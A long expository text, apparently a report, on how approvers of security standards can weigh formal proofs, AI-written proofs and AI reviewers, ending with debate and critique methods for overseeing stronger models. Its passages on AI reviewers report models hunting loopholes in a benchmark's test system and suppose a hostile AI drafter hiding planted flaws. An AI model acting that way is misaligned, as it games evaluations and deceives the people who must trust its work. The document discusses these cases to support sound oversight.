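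Tamarin looks for a counterexample by working backwards. Suppose that Bob has finished a run with Alice, who never started one with him. Bob must have received his nonce, Nb, encrypted with his key. He had sent Nb only in a reply that Alice alone could decrypt, so Alice must have decrypted it and passed Nb on. In the 1978 protocol, she would do so if she had started a run with a dishonest user, because the reply does not name its sender. This is Lowe's attack. In the repaired protocol, the reply names Bob, so Alice would pass Nb on only if she had started a run with him, which contradicts the starting assumption. Once every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds for any number of simultaneous runs, whereas Lowe's original search with FDR covered only a small system.

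The search may never finish. ProVerif reduces this problem by overestimating what the attacker can do, but as a result it fails to verify some secure protocols. Tamarin follows the protocol more exactly, but often needs a specialist to supply intermediate steps. Both usually treat encryption as perfect, an idealisation that Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner objected to. A reduction does not need that idealisation, but it is much harder to write and check for a large protocol.

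A mistake in the model can also make a property hold trivially. For example, if a typing error prevents Bob from ever finishing a run, the model satisfies the property that he never finishes one with the wrong person. Analysts therefore have the program confirm that an honest run can finish.

### How a true proof can mislead

A correct proof can leave a standard's users insecure in three ways. The theorem may cover the wrong property, for example by establishing only that a key stays secret, although users also need to know who shares it. The model may omit something real, such as the time a calculation takes, which leaked information about passwords in Dragonfly. Or a product may depart from the specification, so the proof no longer applies to it.

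Two well-known analyses, of TLS 1.3 and of 5G, caught problems like these in time to be useful. In 2016 Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe used Tamarin to analyse the tenth draft of TLS 1.3. Their model let an attacker combine any number of full connections and resumed ones, which reuse a key from an earlier session, in any order. The draft met its main goals. They also modelled the proposed addition, which would have let a server ask a client to prove its identity later in a connection, and found that a dishonest server could impersonate a client by passing the client's signature to another server. The attack worked only on resumed connections, where the signed data no longer tied the signature to one particular server.

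The cause resembles the missing name in the Needham-Schroeder protocol, but this flaw depended on a combination of features, so someone reading the addition alone could easily have missed it. People had already suggested including more information in the signature, and the attack proved that this was necessary.

5G phones use a protocol called 5G-AKA to agree on a key with their home network, often through another operator's network. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile phone standards, had already standardised the protocol when Basin, Radomirović and colleagues modelled it in *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018). They describe theirs as the first comprehensive formal model of any protocol in its family. They first had to extract precise requirements from the standards, and they found that some security goals were missing. They then used the Tamarin prover to find the fewest assumptions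 under which each goal would hold. Some critical goals failed without assumptions that the standard did not mention.

The work was slow. *It Takes a Village* reports that the analysts began by studying the documents in depth and consulting people involved in the standardisation. After they had built the model, the proofs took some further person-months. The analysis also found a fairly simple replay attack on the privacy of the user's identity, which exploited the way a phone and its network resynchronise their counters.

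Cas Cremers and Martin Dehnel-Wild examined 5G-AKA again in 2019 with a model that separated all the parties in the specification. They found that the protocol's security depended on unstated assumptions about the channels between those parties. An operator could follow the specification and still build a system that confused two users' sessions. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild worked with 3GPP on fixes.

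In both 5G analyses, much of the benefit came from having to state exactly what the protocol was meant to achieve and what it assumed. An approver can ask for those statements even if nobody has time to complete a proof.

### Three proofs that did not prevent a break

OCB2 is a method of using a cipher such as AES to encrypt messages and detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who obtained the encryption of one chosen message could forge another. Tetsu Iwata and Bertram Poettering later showed that attackers could also recover the contents of messages.

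This failure came from an error in the proof itself, not from any of the three gaps. The proof relied on a result about one of OCB2's components that held only if a design used the component in a certain way, and OCB2 did not always do so. Cryptographers missed the mismatch for fourteen years, even though the proof was published and the design was famous. ISO later removed OCB2 from the standard.

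WPA2, which secured most Wi-Fi networks for over a decade, is a clearer case of a true proof that misled people. Its handshake uses four messages to agree on a key, and in 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the handshake was secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described the KRACK attacks. If the fourth message does not arrive, the network resends the third and the device reinstalls the same key, which resets a counter whose values must never repeat under one key. An attacker who blocked the fourth message could therefore make those values repeat and, depending on the configuration, decrypt, replay or forge traffic.

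The attacks did not contradict the theorem, because the key stayed secret and both parties were who they claimed to be. The gap was in the model, which omitted key installation. The proven property was also too narrow, since users care about the key only because it keeps their traffic private. But a broader property would not have helped unless the model had also included key installation.

TLS 1.3 had received far more formal analysis than WPA2 by 2019, when Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published the "Selfie" attack on it, a year after the standard came out. TLS lets two devices authenticate each other with a key they already share, without certificates. If either device can both open and accept connections, an attacker can send that device's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself but identifies its peer as the other device. Researchers had already found a similar reflection attack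 in ISO/IEC 9798.

The gap was again in the model, because earlier proofs had assumed that one holder of each key always opened connections and the other always accepted them, which the standard did not require. Ordinary web browsing was not affected because it uses certificates. The IETF later published guidance on using shared keys safely.

These cases are not enough to estimate how often proved designs fail. But in both WPA2 and TLS 1.3, the experts made a mistake in choosing what to model, and readers of a proof can easily miss that kind of mistake. An approver should ask the analysts what their model leaves out, then ask someone who knows how products use the protocol whether those omissions matter.

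### The TLS group's triage team

The IETF's TLS working group now tries to decide early which changes need formal analysis. Connolly (March 2024) suggested a panel of specialists in *Proposal*, and the panel became the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT). The working group's *tls-fatt* page describes how the team should work.

When the group adopts a draft, its chairs decide whether to consult the team. They probably would for a change in how TLS authenticates people or derives keys, but not for a change in the format of a log file. The team then usually has a month to recommend what analysis the draft needs, which may be none, an update to a handwritten proof, or a new model in a specific tool. It also estimates how much work the analysis would take, but somebody else has to do it. When the draft reaches the working group's last call, the chairs ask the team whether the finished analysis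 supports the claimed properties.

The team deliberates in private, publishes its conclusions, and names the members who contributed to each report. Its advice is not binding, and if the team takes too long, the draft proceeds without it. A summary of its review should go to the IESG with the draft. The summary helps an approver who cannot read a formal model, because it records whether specialists wanted an analysis and whether anyone did it.

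The process is not settled. In slides from a late 2024 meeting, IETF's *TLS FATT* called the description a work in progress, and the group's page still describes the process as "under discussion and development." Sardar (2026), who does such analyses, criticised the process in May in *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*. A draft's authors may contact the team directly, but other working group members may not, even if they are doing the analysis. For one draft, on logging in with passwords, the authors seemed ready for last call before anyone had announced which team member would handle it. Sardar also credits formal analysis with finding vulnerabilities in a proposal for devices to prove what software they run, and says the IETF set up a separate working group to deal with the problem.

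The sharpest dispute concerns a draft that would let TLS connections rely on ML-KEM alone. Combining it with an older method would force an attacker to break both. By Sardar's count, around 25 participants opposed the draft at its most recent last call. The chairs did not send it to the team. *Clarification on the FATT Process*, a message on the group's mailing list, explained that this decision was the chairs' to make. Their reason was that ML-KEM fits into a well-defined place in TLS without changing the protocol. Critics replied that existing ProVerif proofs of TLS depend on a mathematical symmetry in the older method that ML-KEM lacks.

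If the critics are right about the symmetry, replacing one primitive with another can invalidate a protocol's proof even though the messages look the same. That seems a good reason to consult the team. But formal analysis would probably not end the dispute. It can confirm that the combination stays secure if either part fails, which hardly anyone doubts, but people would still have to decide whether the extra protection is worth the drawbacks.

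### What a proof checker settles

AI systems can now write proofs that are far too long for a person to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. People can rely on the result without reading those lines because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so it is very hard to get an invalid proof past it.

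Machine checking removes the kind of error that undid OCB2. A checker would not have accepted the use of the result about OCB2's component without a proof that OCB2 met the result's condition. The check also doesn't depend on whether the drafter is honest, eager for approval or hostile, which is true of few other kinds of evidence available to an approver.

Someone still has to check the theorem statement and every definition it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line that a schoolchild can understand, but a theorem about a protocol depends on definitions of the protocol, the attacker and a successful attack, which together may take hundreds of lines. A small mistake in any of them can leave a theorem that is true but useless, and it often takes an expert to notice. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the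 hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the WPA2 and Selfie cases support their point.

If one AI system writes the specification, the model and the theorem, all three could contain the same misunderstanding, and the checker would still accept the proof. Training for approval might also favour the theorem that is easiest to prove over the one users need. A hostile drafter could choose definitions that exclude a flaw it had planted. Someone independent should therefore write the theorem statement, or at least read it closely.

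AI-written proofs have already helped with new work in cryptography. Succinct, a cryptography company, had a tool called VEIL that relied on thirty pages of new arguments no outside reviewer had checked. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude restated the main theorems in Lean and produced strong evidence that they follow from their assumptions. Dalal does not consider this a substitute for peer review. This is sensible, because peer reviewers would also ask whether the assumptions are reasonable.

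*libshrincs* (2026) describes a more complete chain of proofs for a program that makes digital signatures. One proof shows that the program, written in C, does what its specification prescribes. Another formalises the argument that the signature scheme is secure. The developers needed both because a program can correctly implement an insecure specification. They credit the language models available in 2026 with making the work practical.

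A proof about a program covers only part of what runs on a computer. According to *who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents built a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean without human help. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that somebody, with help from Claude, then ran lean-zip 105 million times on test inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

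### Getting from a document to a model

Before anyone can prove that a protocol meets its security goals, someone has to identify those goals in the protocol's documents. Huang, Li and colleagues (*SecGoal*, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. They marked 391 statements of security goals, corresponding to 131 formal properties, in the documents for 15 widely used protocols, including TLS 1.3 and 5G-AKA. On average, these statements made up only 2.5% of the text.

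Without worked examples in their instructions, the larger models found the statements behind 94% to 98% of the properties. But only 20% to 32% of the passages they selected were goals, so an analyst would have to discard most of them. Huang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Gemma2-9B, on some of the protocols and tested it on others. Its selections were right 67% of the time, and it still covered 98% of the properties.

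For an approver, missing a goal is worse than discarding a few irrelevant passages, so these results are fairly encouraging. They may slightly overstate the models' performance, however. A language model produced the first list of candidate goals, which two doctoral researchers corrected and a professor adjudicated. The researchers added goals the model had omitted, but people checking a list may overlook the same things as its author.

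Turning goals into formal properties was harder. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the goals, the surrounding text, and a description of the protocol's messages that people had prepared. For Needham and Schroeder's other 1978 protocol, which uses no public keys, it recovered every property. For SPDM, which lets hardware components authenticate each other, it worked from goals the smaller model had selected, after experts had removed the mistakes. It recovered 71% of the properties on the experts' list, but only 27% of the properties it generated matched that list. Stronger models released since then may do better.

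Another limit is that the system was designed to extract only goals that a document states or supports. Even with a stronger model, it would not supply the goals and assumptions missing from the 5G standard. Similarly, if an AI drafter left out a goal, nobody could extract it from the resulting document.

Other researchers have had language models write the protocol model itself. Ziyu Mao and colleagues built a system in 2025 that uses an intermediate formal language to produce a model that a tool can run. Qiang Li and colleagues started from the "Alice and Bob" notation that specifications often use to list messages. Huang and colleagues consider this line of work incomplete because the systems either need a person to translate the document first or leave out the security goals. They say that getting all the way from a raw document to a finished proof is an open challenge. One of their 15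 protocols, OPC UA, which connects industrial machines, has 216 possible configurations, not counting different kinds of attacker, so a single model would cover only a fraction of what the standard allows.

Formalising existing software seems to be easier. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits with a couple of short prompts, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but point out that it does not show whether the code is correct. The same is true of a protocol model that an AI system writes in an afternoon. If the model reveals a real attack, an approver can act on it at once, but if it reveals none, somebody still has to judge the model.

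### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

The largest body of AI-written security proofs is about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

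The project began with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs that someone has tried. The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement about every input up to a certain size, and Claude wrote proofs for a checker called Rocq. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code).

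That guarantee holds within a model where each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of the Linux operating system. It covers the parts of a library that the tests reach and does not rule out other kinds of bug. Claude patched some libraries before proving the property, so those proofs apply to the patched versions. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs and several hundred bugs found. The work took a few weeks.

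This remarkable result helps close the gap between a specification and the products built from it, since memory errors are a common cause of product failures. But it does not show whether a security standard is sound. Claude could prove that a library faithfully implementing the 1978 Needham-Schroeder protocol never crashes, but the intruder in Lowe's example could still take the £1000.

The project could also use one simple property for every library, because nobody wants any program to crash. Protocols have no such shared property because each has its own goals, and, as with 5G, its designers may not have written them all down. OpenNET reports a related proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of a compression method follows the method's RFC. A similar proof for a security standard would be valuable to people who buy products.

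### What an approver can confirm alone

With an ordinary programmer's help, an approver can run the proof checker and see whether it accepts the proof. They should run it on their own machine instead of relying on the drafter's report. Lean can also list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, including any placeholder left for a missing step.

The approver can check that the analysis covers the exact version awaiting a signature. An addition to an otherwise sound draft made the attack on TLS 1.3 possible, so a proof for an earlier version may give very little assurance about a later one. If the document has changed, the analyst should say in writing whether the proof still applies.

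An approver who knows no cryptography can still check whether a draft states its security goals. Sardar wants drafts to include a description of the attacker, a diagram of the protocol, and goals in plain language, such as "server authentication holds unless a certain key leaks." The approver can then compare these goals with what users need. For example, someone who knew nothing about 5G's counters could have asked whether the protocol was meant to stop strangers from tracking a phone's owner.

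A specialist has to judge whether the formal theorem means the same as the plain sentence, and whether the model includes what real attackers and devices can do. The specialist also has to judge the assumptions about primitives and conditions such as one signature per key. But a proof checker can verify the millions of lines of proof, so the specialist can concentrate on the statement and the model, which may take days to read.

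## Using AI systems as reviewers

Specialists who can judge a formal model, or who have time to search a whole draft for flaws, are hard to find. AI systems can now do part of that search. In 2026 they found weaknesses that experts had missed, including one in a serious candidate for a NIST standard. People then had to check whether each reported weakness was real, which sometimes took longer than finding it. An approver who wants to use AI review has to plan for both the search and the checking.

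### HAWK, a flaw that anyone could check

The clearest case is HAWK, a signature scheme that its designers withdrew in July. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before the model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness that roughly halves the effective strength of its keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, and one found a way to use the decisive idea after another had dismissed it as infeasible. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

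The attack needed little new mathematics. Saarinen (2026) points out in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients. NIST had asked for more analysis of the assumption that turned out to be weak. The model's advantage was probably thoroughness, which a volunteer reviewer with a few weeks seldom has time for.

The weakness was easy to confirm. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe a program that recovers a working secret key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge. The program then signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with HAWK's own reference software. The Hacker News (2026) reported that recovering the key takes just under four hours on a large server. An approver who understood none of the mathematics could ask a programmer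 to make a fresh key, choose the message and watch the program run.

That program covers only the small version. For HAWK-512, which was meant for real use, the estimated number of basic operations needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical, and this estimate rests on an argument. But the approver also had the response of HAWK's designers, to whom Anthropic had sent the attack in June. On 29 July, the day after the attack became public, they confirmed the main claim and withdrew the scheme because the obvious repairs would have made it uncompetitive. Designers have more to lose than anyone from a flaw in their work, so a non-expert can give their agreement a lot of weight.

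### Seven-round AES and the cost of checking

AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, according to Anthropic. The attack doesn't affect the full cipher, and nobody could carry it out even on seven rounds, because it needs about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, all encrypted under one key.

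The model found this improvement in about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, and Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning the subject, checking the method and writing it up. They were not cryptographers, and specialists might have been quicker. But nobody could confirm the result by running the full attack on the real seven-round cipher. The researchers ran a complete version only against a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For the real cipher, they measured parts of the attack separately and calculated the resources the whole would need.

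Even the size of the improvement depends on how it is measured. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that the headline figure counts only calculation time. The attack needs as many messages as before. The usual measure is the largest of an attack's resource requirements, and a rebalanced version of the attack lowers that from 2⁹⁹ to 2⁹⁶·³, a factor of about six and a half. An approver who knew only the headline figure could not have worked this out.

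On the blog Cryptography Engineering the day after the announcement, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that verification is now the bottleneck. In Green's experience, models can produce real results but are much better at producing misleading ones that look real. Anyone can check a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, by running it. Checking a claimed speed-up takes an expert reader or a machine-checked proof, and even with such a proof an expert has to check the theorem statement.

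### Claimed flaws without a demonstration

About a month before Anthropic's announcement, Nelson, Limbrey and two colleagues (2026) described a far more damaging attack on HAWK in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. They argued that, if four assumptions about numbers held, an attacker could recover the secret key in time that grows fairly slowly with the key's size. They called the assumptions "very plausible" but had not tested them, so they did not claim to have broken HAWK.

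Saarinen tried to build the attack with two AI models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. A quantity that had to grow slowly for the attack to work rose from 242 to 87,330 when the problem size doubled. Saarinen traced the trouble to the fourth assumption. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the mistake five days after their paper appeared.

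Within five weeks there were two claims against the same design, one false and one true. A non-expert who read both papers would have had little chance of telling which was true without the program and the responses of the people involved.

Other claims remain unresolved for longer. ISO standardised an encryption scheme called Classic McEliece this year, and Saarinen discusses a recent paper that sketches a way to decrypt messages encrypted with it. The method could not be tested from end to end, and Saarinen had found no convincing evidence for or against it.

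According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, Saarinen wants every AI-assisted attack to come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. That is sensible to ask of people who report flaws, but an approver shouldn't ignore a report because it has neither. The TLS working group repeatedly waited for working attacks and had to repair its standard afterwards. An approver can act on a demonstrated flaw at once, but has to send a flaw supported only by argument to a specialist and should wait for the answer before signing.

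### How often AI reviewers miss a broken design

In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models miss known flaws in cryptographic primitives. They collected 49 designs that people had already broken in practice, nearly all of them early entries in NIST competitions. Each model received a design's source code and documentation and had to write a program that carried out an attack. A separate program held the secret keys and re-ran each attack with new keys, so nobody had to judge the model's reasoning. A design counted as broken if either of two attempts succeeded.

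| Model | Broken, of 49 | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 35% |

These figures probably overstate how well the models would review new specifications. About 22% of each model's successes exploited bugs in the reference software instead of flaws in the design, and the models may have remembered published attacks. As a partial control for memory, the researchers included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose strongest published attack appeared after the models' training data ended. Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 broke its core under some test conditions, but none of them reproduced that attack.

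In another respect, the figures understate what the models can do. The models usually identified the right weakness but ran out of time turning it into a working program. A specialist could have used their notes, but an approver would have had only an argument that the flaw existed, without a program to demonstrate it. No model broke SIKE, which people had broken in 2022.

The benchmark also includes 142 designs. Four have known attacks that were too slow for the first group, and the researchers had found no published practical attack on the rest. The five models broke 14 of the 142 at full strength, but ten of those breaks exploited software bugs. Two exploited gaps in a specification, where a programmer could follow the text faithfully and still build something insecure. All five models exploited one of those gaps. The remaining two exploited flaws in the designs themselves, which the researchers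 believe nobody had reported before. One was in KINDI, an encryption scheme submitted to NIST with a security proof that relied on a false intermediate result.

An approver may have trouble getting this kind of review. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work.

### Reading protocol text

Most approvers have to sign a prose document, and no program can confirm that a sentence in it is wrong. Three studies examine tasks closer to approving such a document.

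In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for situations where a valid message can arrive but the text doesn't settle what the receiver should do, either because there is no rule or because the rule allows incompatible actions. Their tool, SpecLens, gathers the text about one procedure and asks a language model narrow questions about it, such as what triggers a step, what the step changes, and whether two steps can happen in either order. The model then turns each suspected gap into a small formal description, and an ordinary program checks whether different readings would lead to different behaviour.

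The researchers applied SpecLens to 36 procedures from six mobile-network protocols. With GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, it produced 197 findings. Comparing two implementations confirmed 40 of them, and two experts agreed on another 145. The remaining findings, about 6%, lacked full support. Across all the models used, tests on the two implementations confirmed 60 real differences in behaviour. For example, if a network sends a base station a request to close several data sessions and one of them no longer exists, one implementation closes the rest while the other disconnects the phone completely.

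Stronger models did much worse without this structure. Dang and colleagues gave whole specifications to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 and let them work as they liked. Only 244 of their 530 findings, or 46%, were genuine. In 185 cases, the models reported an omission where the standard deliberately leaves a choice open. In a smaller comparison, Opus 5 fully recovered only 14 of 36 SpecLens findings.

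Nobody knows how many ambiguities SpecLens missed, because no complete list exists to compare its findings with. SpecLens also examined one procedure at a time, so it could not find flaws that depend on several documents. Many ambiguities affect compatibility more than security.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, estimated how often models miss known weaknesses. When members of 3GPP correct a mobile-phone standard, they file a form that explains what was wrong. The researchers selected 200 security-related corrections, showed models the old text, and asked them to find the weakness. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found about 89 of the 200 on one attempt and 128 within five. It missed 36% even after five attempts, and an approver would not know which of the five answers to believe. Another AI model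 marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against the judgement of eight doctoral students.

In a separate test, a small model they trained identified the weaknesses behind all 30 known attacks, but it had ten attempts at each, and the researchers had already picked out the relevant passages. Finding those passages in a standard thousands of pages long is a large part of a real reviewer's work.

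In *RFCLLM*, Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested whether AI models can follow a protocol from one state to the next, a skill reviewers need before they can look for flaws. They asked eight models 1,482 questions about 16 internet protocols, such as what happens if a certain message arrives while a connection is closing. The average score was 0.47, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.54. Models predicted the next state correctly 80% of the time, but correctly listed all the routes between two states only 32% of the time.

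The RFC's prose caused much of the difficulty. When the researchers asked what condition causes a given change of state, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92 with a handmade table of the protocol's rules and 0.28 with the relevant passages of the RFC. It scored 0.24 with no text, presumably from memory, which would not help with a newly drafted protocol. The overall averages include questions asked without any text, so they understate what a model can do with good material. The researchers also limited the length of answers.

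The models in the studies by Dong and Chen are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones would probably score higher. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 suggest that false alarms may not fall as quickly as misses.

### What a clean report is worth

A draft may still be flawed when an AI reviewer reports no problems, so the value of a clean report depends on how often the reviewer misses flaws. Suppose that 20 of 100 drafts contain a serious flaw and the reviewer raises no false alarms. With Mythos 5's miss rate of 14%, about three of the 83 drafts with clean reports would be flawed. With o3-mini's miss rate of 36%, about seven of 87 would be. A clean report from either model is useful because it lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to under 4% with Mythos 5 and about 8% with o3-mini.

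But nobody has shown that either rate applies to an AI-drafted security protocol. Both were measured on flaws that people had already found, which may be easier to find, and neither study tested flaws that a drafter had hidden on purpose. A standards body that keeps good records of its corrections could test an AI reviewer on them, as Dong and colleagues did, to get at least a miss rate for its own kind of document.

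A clean report may also mean that the reviewer did not try very hard. In its first runs on AES, Mythos Preview concluded that there was "nothing easy to find", and it produced its result only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking. In the benchmark, most models that judged a design to be secure spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test system. Opus 4.8, the exception, tested a real attack before conceding. An approver should therefore ask the reviewer for a record of what it tried, as well as its verdict.

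### Shared blind spots

If similar AI systems write and review a draft, both may overlook the same flaw. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The tests did not involve security specifications, but the same problems could arise there, for instance because different companies train their models on much of the same text, including RFC passages with known errors.

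*When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (Ivezic, 2026) applies this worry to human experts. In July two groups proved the same result without knowing of each other's work. They learned of the overlap before posting their papers about three hours apart, and both credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the main ideas. Ivezic accepts that agreement on a correct answer is no evidence of shared mistakes, but argues that two experts who used the same model may count as less than two independent opinions.

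The usual reply is to use models from different companies, as Saarinen does, and this helps. After Anthropic's model attacked HAWK, a researcher posted a weaker attack that GPT-5.6 had found by a different route. The three small models that Dang and colleagues used with SpecLens also differed, with all three agreeing on only 5% to 17% of the gaps. Such a low overlap suggests that each model adds something, but also that all three missed many other gaps.

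In Fluri and colleagues' results, the best single model broke 42 of the 49 designs, and the five models between them broke 46. Three designs escaped all five, although the chance of even one doing so would have been about 4% if the models' misses had been unrelated. The most likely reason is that some attacks are hard for every model, even if the models don't share a misunderstanding. Either way, five clean reports give an approver much less than five times the assurance of one.

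Ivezic recommends a practice from a recent note by Michael David Gardiner, which lists who found each point and how thoroughly anyone had checked it. An approver can ask for such a list, along with the name of every model the drafter and reviewers used. A proof checker is also useful because it shares no training with those models.

### False reports

Somebody has to read everything an AI reviewer produces. Of the 530 findings from GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which covered only six protocols, 286 were not genuine ambiguities. If an expert needed half an hour to reject each of those, rejecting them all would take 143 hours. Dong and colleagues warned that unverified findings could overwhelm analysts instead of helping them.

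Software maintainers have already had to deal with unreliable AI-generated security reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote that about a fifth of the security reports it had received that year appeared to be AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all the reports had identified genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people, sometimes for hours. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026.

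Better models do not eliminate reviewers' workload, because correct reports also take time to check. Anthropic expects academic cryptography to follow the same path as software security, where models find real bugs faster than people can check and fix them. Daniel Apon, a cryptographer who confirmed the HAWK result, has called for a common standard for judging AI-generated claims before they overwhelm human reviewers.

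SpecLens shows that a good filter can remove most false alarms before a person sees them. It requires each finding to cite the text and to describe how the protocol could reach the problematic state. An approver can ask for both without knowing cryptography. An expert must judge the remaining findings, so the approver should reserve that expert's time before commissioning the review.

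## Debate and critique for a judge who knows less

When an AI reviewer reports a flaw in a draft, it usually takes an expert to decide whether to believe the report. Researchers have looked for ways to let a less skilled judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decide using arguments supplied by AI systems. An approver who has to sign an AI-drafted standard is in much the same position as this judge.

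In the simplest arrangement, called consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. An approver who questions the drafting AI about its own draft is already doing this. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people who use AI are often in the judge's position when they decide whether to accept an answer. Consultancy works badly if the consultant is wrong or dishonest. In experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

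A critique model can help by pointing out what is wrong with somebody else's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, describe a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the same idea to AI-written code in 2024. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that such critics also report problems that don't exist. They add that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise.

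### How a debate narrows the dispute

Debate lets the other side answer the critic. Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Each debater tries to lead the judge to a point where the opponent is clearly wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an imaginary example in which one AI system has written a large change to a program and another reviews it:

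1. The reviewer claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
2. The programmer works through the function on that input and argues that the result is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, saying that a library function doesn't behave as the programmer claims.
4. The programmer cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library.

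The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

### The theorem and what it assumes

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer through a perfectly played debate with a polynomial number of steps. A judge who only checks one system's answer and evidence can handle only the problems in NP, a class that most researchers believe is much smaller.

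Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2²⁵⁶, a range with far too many numbers for anyone to test. She also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 256 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then check whether that number is prime.

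The theorem assumes perfect play and debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know which half is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. The theorem also assumes that the judge always gets the last small question right. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with people.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, and two AI debaters chose which ones to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not fake a pixel, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the evidence shown to the judge cannot be a lie. Quotations from a specification meet this condition because an approver can look them up, but a debater's claim about how hard a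 cipher is to break does not.

### Early tests with non-experts

To test these methods, researchers need a task that the judge cannot do well but someone else can grade. One test design, called sandwiching, uses a model that does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model, and the researchers compare the non-experts' answers with the experts' answers.

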